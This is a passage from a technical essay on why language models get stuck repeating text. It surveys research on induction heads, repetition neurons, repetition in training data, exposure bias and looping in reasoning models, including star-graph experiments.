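That could explain why a loop is hard to leave. To move on, a writer needs to know what the text has already covered and what should come next. A model that hasn't learned such long-range patterns can't use distant text much to find a new sentence, but that text still makes the repeated sentence more probable.

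Guan and Huang tested this idea by training GPT-2 from scratch on three sets of 20,000 examples. They then generated text with greedy decoding and counted the outputs that fell into loops.

| Training examples | Outputs that fell into loops |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia text | 60.42% |
| 30 unrelated sentences each | 96.04% |
| 30 unrelated sentences each, with at most one token shared among any five neighbours | 1.67% |

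A model trained on unrelated sentences could not learn how one sentence leads to the next, but it could learn to reuse distant words, because common words still recurred across the sentences. When the sentences shared almost no words, the model could learn neither, and it rarely looped.

The experiment shows that lacking long-range knowledge isn't enough to cause loops, since the model in the last row also lacked it and hardly ever looped. It is less clear what else is needed. The training set that led to the most loops also had more than twice as many repeated tokens as the ordinary text, so the results could equally be explained by models repeating because their training data do.

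### How an induction head copies

Induction heads are the best-understood mechanism for copying from the context. Suppose that a story mentions "Ada Quill", a name the model has never seen, and later reaches "Ada" again. Treating each word as one token, the model predicts "Quill" in three steps:

1. **Recording the previous token.** When the model processes the first "Quill", an attention head in an early layer looks one position back and adds information about "Ada" to the vector for "Quill".
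2. **Finding the match.** At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions whose previous token was "Ada". It finds the first "Quill".
3. **Copying.** The induction head passes on the identity of the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Quill".

The mechanism needs two layers because the later head relies on information the earlier one wrote. It works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. If the model writes "Quill", that becomes the current token, and the later head can look for whatever followed it last time. Repeating these steps lets the model copy a whole sentence.

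A simplified calculation shows how induction heads could produce self-reinforcement. Suppose that a matching position receives 20 times as much attention as any other. The context contains 180 other tokens and n copies of a ten-token sentence, each with one matching position. The share of attention on the matches is

20n / (20n + 9n + 180)

This share is 10% for one copy, 31% for five and 53% for twenty. It always stays below 20/29, or 69%, because each new copy also adds nine positions that don't match. Like the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured, the share rises quickly at first and then levels off. The numbers are invented, and real models combine many heads, but the example shows that the copying signal can grow even if the copying rule doesn't change.

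People predict repeated text differently from a model that copies in this way. Researchers compared the next-word predictions of people and GPT-2 on texts made by repeating passages. The predictions matched closely the first time a passage appeared, but quickly diverged when it was repeated. The researchers traced the difference to attention heads in a middle layer of GPT-2. Making those heads favour recent words brought the model's predictions much closer to people's.

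Models learn to copy partly because copying lowers the training loss. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) removed this incentive with a training method called Hapax. When a sequence of two or more tokens recurs in the context, Hapax leaves every token of the repeat after the first out of the loss, so predicting them correctly doesn't lower it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* compares models with a billion weights trained with and without Hapax. Counting how often each kind of model loops would show how much looping depends on this incentive.

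When induction heads form depends on the data as well as the simplicity of the rule. They form early in training, in models of every size with at least two layers. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that a simple equation based on batch size and context length predicts when they appear. They are more likely to form when word pairs recur often and the second word reliably follows the first. This gives some support to the objection by Biderman and colleagues that networks learn common patterns first.

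### Repetition neurons

Induction heads are part of the attention layers. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for a corresponding mechanism in the feed-forward layers, where a neuron is a single output of the activation function. They collected 1,000 looping texts each from Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model. They counted a text as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

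One study compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. Most neurons hardly changed, but a few, called repetition neurons, became much more active. In Gemma-2B, the most strongly affected neurons grew more active as the loop went on. In every model, repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

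Hiraoka and Inui tested whether the neurons cause loops or only respond to them by switching the neurons off at the point where repetition began in 100 new texts. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and changed perplexity little. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had less effect.

They also switched the neurons on in texts that had not looped, by adding 1 to each activation from the 51st token onwards. More of the texts then looped. In one about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence normally, then went back and copied sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context and don't simply favour common words. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though, so a model may start repeating itself when something disturbs its internal vectors.

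Hiraoka and Inui conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of repetitive loops. That figure is better read as the share of loops prevented by switching those neurons off. Other neurons may take over when some are switched off, in which case the true contribution would be larger.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, examined how the neurons and the heads work together in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They gave the model ten labelled examples of letter or word sequences, some of which followed a pattern, such as XHXH. The model then had to label a new sequence. The researchers measured how many of the patterned sequences it labelled correctly, and how far this share fell when they switched off different components:

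| Components switched off | Fall in correct labels for patterned sequences, across five tasks |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | 2 to 7 percentage points |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | 38 to 68 points |
| 3% of attention heads, those that best match the induction pattern | 53 to 77 points |
| The late-layer neurons and the heads together | Over 90 points in three of the five tasks |

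Switching off the same late-layer neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 40%. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads also reduced loops sharply, but switching off more heads brought some of the repetition back. Switching off middle-layer neurons, by contrast, reduced loops while doing little harm to pattern recognition, which makes them a more promising target for a remedy.

Doan and colleagues propose a chain in which induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the repeated output. Their main evidence is that switching off both does more damage than switching off either alone. But if the neurons acted only on a signal from the heads, removing the heads would deactivate them, and removing the neurons as well would change nothing. The extra damage therefore suggests that the two work partly in parallel. A strict chain is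 still possible if the remaining 97% of heads kept sending a weaker signal. The evidence from their positions is mixed. In Gemma-2B, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18, as a chain would require, but Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment between the two in Pythia or LLaMA.

### Two mechanisms for repetition

Most of these experiments start with text that already repeats, so they explain how a loop continues better than how it begins. In 2025, researchers compared the two situations in Pythia models, mainly one with 1.4 billion weights. Given ordinary text, the model fell into loops by itself for 82.5% of the prompts. When the prompt already contained repetition and called for copying, the model always repeated.

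Prompted copying and spontaneous repetition produced similar outputs, but the model's internal activity differed. When the prompt called for copying, the model relied on a small set of attention heads that gradually specialised during training. Its probabilities were spread out at first and became much more concentrated around the second cycle. Spontaneous repetition appeared early in training and involved weaker activity across many heads, with no clearly defined circuit. The model gave its chosen tokens high probability from the first cycles, and its attention fell disproportionately on tokens that carry little information. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it can't find anything relevant in the context.

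Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the prompt already contained several cycles, the model asked to copy usually kept repeating the same sequence under nucleus sampling. In spontaneous loops, sampling was more likely to change what the model repeated than to stop the repetition.

However, the two conditions became more alike in later cycles, and a Pythia model with only 70 million weights relied on the same two heads in both. The analysis concentrated on attention heads, so spontaneous loops may have a more definite mechanism in the feed-forward layers, where Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons.

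Spontaneous repetition better fits the idea of a simple pattern that models learn early, because it appears before the copying heads have specialised and doesn't need them. But Guan and Huang proposed that models first learn to copy from their input, whereas spontaneous repetition looks more like a failure to use the input, much like the unigram stage. Copying through induction heads is also simple, but it develops later.

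A typical loop may involve both mechanisms. The context provides little basis for a new sentence, so greedy decoding picks a familiar one. Once that sentence has appeared twice, the induction heads can copy it, and each further repetition strengthens their signal. Nobody has yet traced individual loops from their first token to see whether the induction heads do take over from the first mechanism.

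## Is repetition in the training data a better explanation?

The amount of repetition in the training text strongly affects how often a model loops, but it doesn't explain why the output repeats so much more than the training text does. Simplicity bias might explain the difference.

### Repetition in, repetition out

The simplest rival explanation is that language models repeat because the text they learn from repeats. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, where repetition means words and phrases that recur within a passage, as they do in good writing. Duplicate documents are a separate problem, because a document can appear many times in a collection without repeating any phrase within itself. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that duplicates can raise a model's loss as much as cutting its computing budget by a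 third.

Li and colleagues used five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the passages in each collection by their share of repeated bigrams, then divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate GPT-2 on each part and generated text with greedy decoding. In every collection, the models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text.

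Sorting text by repetition may also sort it by subject and style, so this correlation can't show that repetition itself caused the difference. Models trained on equally repetitive text from different collections also repeated themselves to different degrees.

The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, 48% of the bigrams in its output were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which 5.5% of bigrams are repeats, reduced this to 15%. Fine-tuning instead on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, with 10.3% repeats, raised it to 54%. Again, the two sets also differ in ways other than repetition.

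### Hiding repeated words

Li and colleagues then tried to change the effect of repetition directly. While training GPT-2, they picked out the bigrams that occurred more than once in a passage and hid each one from attention with probability 0.6, separately in every layer. As a control, they hid the same number of random words. The table shows the share of repeated bigrams in greedy output.

| Training text | Human text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden |
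|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.6% | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% |
| Legal texts | 2.8% | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% |
| Web pages | 4.5% | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% |

With ordinary training, the models repeated bigrams 13 to 19 times as often as people did. Hiding repeated words reduced this to 3 to 6 times, a much larger improvement than hiding random words did. Hiding repeated words also made the models worse at predicting human text. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the control.

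This is the best evidence for the training-data account, but it doesn't quite support Li and colleagues' conclusion. Hiding words from attention left repetition just as common in the training text. The models were still trained to predict every repeated word, but they often couldn't attend to the earlier occurrence. The experiment therefore shows that loops depend on learning to use earlier occurrences, which Guan and Huang's hypothesis also implies.

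To study why models learn to repeat text, Li and colleagues also sorted 300 repeated bigrams from Wikipedia by purpose. About half were grammatical, such as phrases with articles and prepositions. About a quarter related to the article's subject, and the rest were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of the later one dropped noticeably only for the phrases about the subject. So most repetition in human text may do little to teach a model to copy, and a simple count of repeats would overstate how much the model has to learn from.

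### Words that many others lead into

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, also trace repetition to the language itself, but they blame words that many other words lead into. They call this property inflow. The inflow of a word j is the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word:

inflow(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i)

Frequency is similar, except that it weights each preceding word by how common that word is:

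frequency(j) = Σᵢ frequency(i) · P(j | i)

A word can therefore have high inflow because it follows many rare words. In the four-word language described earlier, "the" has an inflow of 0.60 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1.23, which is higher than the 1.20 for "dog", even though "dog" is more common.

The idea is that a text which has just left a high-inflow word will easily find its way back, and can then go around the same loop again. To make this precise, Fu and colleagues defined an average repetition probability for a model that sees only the previous word:

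R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

Here B is the matrix of next-word probabilities, without the end-of-text token, and m is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Each diagonal entry of B²ᵏ is the probability of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, enough to go around a loop of k words twice. The trace, tr, is the sum of these entries.

They proved an upper limit on R that increases with inflow, but a higher limit allows more repetition without requiring it. To extend the result to models with longer memories, they assumed that the earlier context shifts the next-word probabilities by small random amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because its shifts consistently favour repetition.

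Fu and colleagues also found that machine translations with more high-inflow pairs contained more repetition. This is a correlation, and common words tend to have high inflow anyway.

### The training objective and the model's own mistakes

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetitive text mainly to the training objective and identify two flaws in it. One is that it depends little on which token the model ranks first. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 0.40. The first spreads the remaining 0.60 over many words, while the second gives 0.45 to a word it has already used. Both have a loss of 0.92 on this token, but greedy decoding picks the correct word from the first model and the repeated word from the second.

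This flaw explains how a model can have a good average loss and still make poor top choices. Welleck and colleagues supported the point with a short extra round of training that penalised repeated phrases. It cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy output from 44% to 14% and left perplexity almost unchanged. But the flaw doesn't explain why the wrong top choices are so often repeats. Something else has to push the errors towards repetition, and simplicity bias is a candidate.

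The other flaw is that the objective trains the model to predict one token at a time given human-written text. When the model generates text, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A mistake creates a context unlike those in training, which makes another mistake more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, worked out how fast such errors can build up. If a model makes an average error of ε per token on human text, its total error over T tokens lies between

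Tε and T²ε

The lower limit applies when errors don't compound at all. With ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the limits are 1 and 100.

They then measured the build-up in a small GPT-2 continuing Wikipedia articles. They had no access to the true probabilities of human writing, so they used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length.

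| Decoding method | Extra error from compounding | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 70% | 81% |
| Pure sampling | 39% | 19% |

Sampling produced the least extra error and the least repetition. But beam search had more extra error and less repetition than greedy decoding, so the two don't always rise together. The stand-in is also a weakness, because it probably has the same tendency to loop. If it assigns the repeated phrase a high probability, the measurement will understate the error from a loop.

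An earlier study, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), reached a different conclusion. It reports that replacing the model's own text with human text brought only a limited improvement, and that the gap between the two didn't widen as the preceding text got longer, which it should have if errors kept compounding.

Guan and Huang object that models prefer repetition even when the preceding text is human-written, so the models' own mistakes can't be the whole cause. The figures from Welleck and colleagues described earlier support this. On their test articles, 35% of the model's top choices repeated one of the preceding 128 words and didn't match the actual next word. The top choices also included only 11,800 different words, compared with 19,800 in the human text, so some of the excess repeats are common words. Repeats can therefore be the top choice too often even without exposure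 bias, although, as with the biased coin, this doesn't prove that the model gives them too high a probability.

Exposure bias could still start a loop. Guan and Huang give an example from a checkpoint saved around when held-out loss began to rise. The model wrote a few fluent sentences and then repeated "the building" over and over. They take this to mean that the model falls back on repetition when the context is unlike its training data. If so, the model's mistakes create unfamiliar contexts, and simplicity bias determines what it writes next. One example is weak evidence, but the two explanations are compatible.

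### Does one cause explain the others?

Li and colleagues argue that the remedies based on these rival explanations work mainly because they penalise repetition in the training data. They tested this by applying each remedy to repeated words only, then to an equal number of words chosen at random.

To reduce repetition, Fu and colleagues merge high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. ScaleGrad adjusts the training signal to favour words that have not yet appeared in the passage. Without either remedy, 47.1% of the bigrams in the output were repeats.

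| Remedy | Applied in full | Repeated words only | Random selection of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging high-inflow pairs | 41.9% | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad | 12.5% | 17.5% | 23.0% |

The merging results support their argument. Merging only the repeated high-inflow pairs, which make up 8% of the training words, worked almost as well as merging all high-inflow pairs, which make up 31%. Merging random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

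ScaleGrad supports the argument less well, because the random version still reduced repetition from 47.1% to 23.0%, about 70% of the full improvement, although a random selection will include some repeated words by chance. More generally, penalising repetition during training should reduce repetition in the output whatever caused it, so the success of such a remedy is weak evidence about the cause.

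Li and colleagues argue that the objective isn't to blame, because their model was trained with the ordinary loss but with repeated words hidden, and it repeated far less. This shows that the loss alone doesn't produce heavy repetition, but it doesn't explain why the loss and ordinary text together produce so much of it.

### Rearranging the same sentences

Guan and Huang's three training sets, described in the last section, are a useful test because all the sentences came from the same Wikipedia articles. Training on ordinary passages led to loops in 60.42% of outputs, training on unrelated sentences in 96.04%, and training on unrelated sentences with almost no shared words in 1.67%.

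The training-data account fits these results well. By Guan and Huang's count, 32% of the tokens in the unrelated sentences had occurred in the previous 128 tokens, compared with 12.5% in the ordinary passages. They suggest that random sentences reuse common words more often than connected prose does. The exact figures are doubtful, since elsewhere they give a rate of 46% for Wikipedia text with the same window, but the data with more repetition did produce more loops.

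They also tested the three models for self-reinforcement. Repeating a sentence made it more probable in the first two models but not in the third. The third model sometimes reused a sentence, but it didn't get stuck on one. A tendency to loop is therefore not an inevitable result of the architecture, because the same network hardly looped when its training text contained nothing to copy.

The low figure is still consistent with simplicity bias. "Avoid the words of the last few sentences" is also a short, general rule, and a network that prefers simple patterns should learn it quickly when the training data always follows it. Similarly, in the prefix-sum task, networks hardly ever wrote the same number twice in a row when their training data contained no such repeats.

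The 96% figure is harder to explain by repetition in the training data. The unrelated sentences reused individual words, but a random selection would rarely contain the same sentence twice in a row. Yet the model went from reusing words to repeating whole phrases endlessly. Its training data can't have contained many examples of this, so the model must have generalised from something simpler. A copying rule that ignores how long the copying has gone on would produce this repetition. Greedy decoding from a model that can barely predict what comes next would also produce it.

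### Seventeen models compared

If training data fully determined repetition, models trained on the same text should repeat in the same way. In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga compared 17 publicly available models to see whether they do.

The test gives a model two random tokens and takes its most probable next token. The model then predicts another token from only the last two, and so on. Vera Zúñiga ran the test from 96 random starting pairs and counted how often the model ended up repeating a single token forever. All the models below were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

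| Model | Weights | Starts that end in one token repeated forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 46% |
| RWKV | 430 million | 1% |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |

Pythia differs sharply from the others at both sizes. It also differs from GPT-Neo across a range of sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion weights for Pythia and 125 million to 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, so the split isn't simply between transformers and other designs.

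Most of these Pythia and GPT-Neo models were drawn to the same token, the line break. In the largest GPT-Neo, 59% of the starts led to it, more than in most of the Pythia models. But after two line breaks, Pythia predicts another, while GPT-Neo almost always predicts a different token. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token attracts the model, and that something else in the trained network determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

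The comparison also tested the inflow account on 13 of the models. It found that common tokens attract the most starts, and that inflow does not improve on a prediction made from frequency alone. In 12 of the models, the token that attracted the most starts was among the top 10% by inflow. But when Vera Zúñiga compared each of these tokens with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, it had higher inflow than those tokens in only one model.

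Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that these results don't refute Li and colleagues. The study only observes finished models, while Li and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. Models from different families also differ in their tokens, optimisers and order of training data, any of which could explain the split. Pythia is the only family trained on the Pile that tends to get stuck on one token, but models trained on other collections also tend to do this.

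The test is also far from normal writing. In four of six models, the single-token endings disappeared when the model could see 16 tokens instead of two. Adding a nine-token prompt also changed the results greatly. Nobody has established how the measure relates to repetition in ordinary output.

A model with a low score can still loop. With only two tokens of context, GPT-Neo must also cycle eventually unless it ends the text, but it cycles through several tokens instead of one. The study shows that training data and size don't determine the *form* of the loop, which is weaker than showing that they don't determine how much a model loops.

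A comparison of two versions of Pythia comes closer to changing the data. The second version was trained on the Pile with most duplicate documents removed, and it scored 43%, nearly the same as the original's 46%. But it went through this smaller collection about one and a half times, which put some of the duplication back. Removing duplicate documents also leaves the repetition within each document, which is the kind Li and colleagues consider important.

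### Do the explanations compete?

Repetition in the training data, simplicity bias and exposure bias are mostly compatible explanations, because they concern different parts of the process. The training data determine which patterns are available to learn. Simplicity bias affects which of those patterns a network learns first and relies on too much. Exposure bias concerns what happens once the model's own output becomes its input.

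Even a network that strongly prefers simple rules needs some repetition to learn from. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* measured how much. The researchers trained 60 small networks on artificial text and varied two quantities. Frequency was the share of positions where a token returned after an earlier appearance. Reliability was the chance that the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed only above a boundary that roughly follows

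reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the token that followed an earlier token has to follow it again about 37% of the time if 10% of positions repeat an earlier token, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. But when neighbouring tokens were otherwise independent, the main measure showed no induction heads even with both quantities at 90%. So although copying is a simple rule, networks don't learn it unless it helps them predict the training data.

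Repetition in the training data doesn't explain how much models repeat themselves. Li and colleagues report that models amplify the repetition in their training text more than tenfold, but they don't explain why. Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of this amplification, since Riley and Chiang found that random samples from their translation models repeated about as often as human text. Simplicity bias has to explain only the rest.

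The two explanations differ on whether the amount of repetition in the training text is all that matters. If it is, two training sets with equal amounts of repetition should produce equally repetitive models. Simplicity bias predicts that the models will differ if one set has simple rules for when to stop repeating and the other has complicated ones.

### A test that would separate them

Researchers could test this with documents that contain invented surnames, which are too rare for a network to repeat just by predicting common words. The documents would reuse an earlier name 80% of the time at half the places where a name is due and 20% of the time at the other half, for an average of 50%.

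In the simple version, a marker word just before each name would show which rate applies. In the complicated version, the rate would depend on whether the number of names so far is odd or even. This is a form of parity, which is hard for networks to learn. Both versions would contain the same amount of repetition.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would add up the probability that the model gives to all the names already mentioned. They would need to do this separately for the two kinds of place, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. A network that has learned to copy names but not when to do so might give earlier names a combined probability of 0.50 everywhere. That is right on average, but far too high at the places where the correct figure is 0.20.

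If only the amount of repetition matters, the two versions should give the same results. If simplicity bias matters, the network trained on the complicated version should overestimate the probability of repetition at the 20% places for longer, and this error should shrink as the network learns the rule. A third version with the simple markers but less repetition overall would show how much the amount matters by itself.

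The same documents could test for exposure bias. The model would choose the names itself, while the researchers supplied all the other words and measured the probability of reuse again at the 20% places. Because they set the rates, they would know the correct probability even after the model had made mistakes. If the excess appeared only when the earlier names were the model's own choices, exposure bias would be the better explanation.

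## Why do reasoning models still get stuck in loops?

Reasoning models loop mainly when they haven't learned the next useful step of a problem. Going back over an earlier step is easy, and it is common in their training text, so it can become the most probable continuation.

The main evidence comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, by Charilaos Pipis, Shivam Garg and colleagues. They measured looping in nine open models, then reproduced it in small networks trained on an artificial task. After a reader pointed out an error in the training of the small networks, the researchers retrained them, which changed some details but not the main conclusions.

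### Which models loop, and on which problems

Pipis and colleagues used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. For each problem, model and temperature, they generated 20 answers of up to about 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

Developers made most of the models by distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's answers. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

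| Model | Answers that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All the models looped less at higher temperatures, and within each family the larger models looped less. The extra reinforcement learning in Phi-4-reasoning-plus made little difference.

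Comparing a student with its teacher avoids the problem in the coin example, where even a perfect model loops under greedy decoding. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would give the same greedy answers, including any loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more often than its teacher, QwQ-32B, so it must have learned different probabilities. This assumes that the training answers were a fair sample of the teacher's output. Developers often filter such answers, and the filtering could explain some of the difference.

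Difficult problems caused more loops. The researchers picked the five easiest and five hardest problems from each 15-problem exam, based on each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They got as far as presenting an answer more often when the problem was easy.

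The measured rate of looping depends heavily on the definition. If a response counts as looping when it repeats a 10-token sequence at least ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rises from 4% to 49%. The researchers read the extra cases across the models and found that nearly all were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the answer had to use many times.

### How an easy step can beat the right one

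Suppose solutions in the training text usually make progress at a certain point but sometimes go back to an earlier step. The step that makes progress differs from problem to problem, while going back always looks the same. A network that can't predict which new step is right has to divide its probability among several candidates.

Pipis and colleagues state this as a proposition. There are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct "hard" action. The training text takes that action with probability 1 − p, and takes an "easy" action, the same one in every situation, with probability p. A learner that can't tell the situations apart must use the same probabilities in all of them. Its average cross-entropy loss is

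L = − p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability it gives the easy action and qᵢ the probability it gives hard action i. The loss is lowest when these match the overall frequencies of the actions:

q₀ = p, and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The easy action comes out on top when n is greater than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3 this is about 2.3, so three situations are enough:

| Situations the learner can't tell apart | Probability of the correct hard action | Probability of the easy action |
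|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Greedy decoding then takes the easy action, although the hard one appears more than twice as often in the training text. If the easy action leads back to the same situation, the model loops. In a language model, an action is usually a short stretch of text. The argument still applies because the log-probability of a stretch is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

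This account differs from Guan and Huang's hypothesis. The learner underestimates the probability of the correct alternative but doesn't overestimate that of repetition, because it gives the easy action exactly the probability it has in the training text.

One contest problem illustrates this in a real model. Twelve letters are randomly paired, each pair is sorted into a two-letter word, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer at the start of the final loop and generated five greedy continuations each from this student model and its teacher. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did.

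They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check whether each contained an idea that helps solve the problem. One of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. So the student gave useful steps much less probability, as the proposition requires. The test doesn't show whether the student spread the missing probability over plausible alternatives.

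### The star-graph task

To study the mechanism in a task where they knew every correct probability, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers to navigate a star graph. A star graph has a root with several branches, each a chain of nodes that ends in a leaf. They added a start node that leads to the root. The network receives a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the start node and a goal leaf, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. The node labels change in every example, so memorising them doesn't help.

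In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy because the network only has to copy the start node's label. Moving forward is also easy except at the root, because every other node has only one outgoing connection. At the root, the network must identify which branch ends at the goal. Earlier research found that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn to make this choice, and later work linked the difficulty to parity.

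The main network had 12 layers and 85 million weights. When the task had five branches of four steps each, the network behaved much as the proposition predicts. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time.

Higher temperatures greatly reduced the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never entered a wrong branch, so they returned to the same branch after every jump. The network therefore had no examples of trying a different branch after a failure.

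In a second version, the training walks include exploration. At the root, they take the right branch with probability 0.5, take a wrong branch with probability 0.2, and jump back with probability 0.3. A network that can't recognise the right branch should give each branch a probability of 0.14 and the jump 0.3. Accuracy was close to zero with greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 the network reached the goal 72% of the time, because sampling let it try several branches.

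When the branches were two steps long, the network learned to choose correctly at the root. It then hardly ever looped at any temperature, and its accuracy was close to 100%.

The researchers also trained smaller networks on the short branches, without exploration and with more possible node labels. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never jumped from the root back to the start. A two-layer network did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network 53 times. So a choice that is easy for a large network can be hard for a small one, which would explain why small reasoning models loop more.

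### Errors that persist

Loops can also arise when there is nothing hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk follows a randomly chosen branch to its end and returns to the start if the leaf is wrong. There are five branches, so the correct probability of each is always 0.2.

The trained network came close to this, with errors of around 0.05 in either direction, but the errors persisted. In 80% of cases, the branch it ranked first on one visit to the root also ranked first on the next. Under greedy decoding, it entered its most visited branch 11.8 times per walk on average and found the goal in 44% of walks. At the higher temperatures tested, it found the goal in about 99% of walks.

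Self-reinforcement can contribute to these errors because the earlier visits are part of the context, but it isn't their only source. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never takes it.

As with the biased coin, the loops don't prove that the network learned badly. Even if the network gave every branch a probability of exactly 0.2, a greedy decoder that breaks ties in a fixed way would always take the same one. The experiment shows that a trained network's errors don't vary enough between visits to supply the randomness that greedy decoding lacks.

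A small change to the training walks removed the loops under greedy decoding. Once a walk had tried a branch, the probability of choosing that branch again dropped by 0.1, and the untried branches shared the difference. After one failure, the tried branch had a probability of 0.10 and the other four had 0.225 each. With greedy decoding, a network trained on these walks never entered the same branch twice and always found the goal. Transformers can easily learn to avoid repetition when the training data follow a simple rule against it. Guan and Huang's results with sentences that shared no words also suggested this.

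A further variant combines persistent errors with a hard choice. There are ten branches. The training walks take the right one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each, and they never enter the other five. Suppose the network can't recognise the right branch, and the walk has just returned from a wrong one. The branch it just left must be one of the four, so its probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the most probable single choice is the branch that has just failed. Under greedy decoding, the trained network entered its most visited branch almost 17 times per walk, even though the training walks took the right branch four times as often as any single wrong one.

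### How a few looping examples make loops harder to leave

In the first star-graph task with exploration, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 however long a loop had lasted. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the root, the probability instead rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of loops per walk increased from 6 to 34.

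A perfect learner would do the same, as in the example of the chants and corrupted files. Going from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping one, so each loop multiplies the odds of an endless walk by almost five. The correct probability of another jump back at the root is:

| Loops so far | Probability of another |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
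| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 6 | 96% |

In the task with random branches, looping walks had to make up 1% of the training data to produce a similar effect. At that share, the probability of the most visited branch rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth.

Once a loop is under way, even a better model may continue it. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) took looping answers from a student model and cut them 200 tokens after the repetition began. When the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continued these answers under greedy decoding, it stayed in the loop in 93% of cases. QwQ-32B had escaped the loop about sorted pairs, but that answer was cut before the repetition had built up. On another contest problem, the student had already repeated the same mistakes several times before its final loop, and all five of QwQ-32B's greedy continuations from that point also got stuck.

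### What temperature can and can't repair

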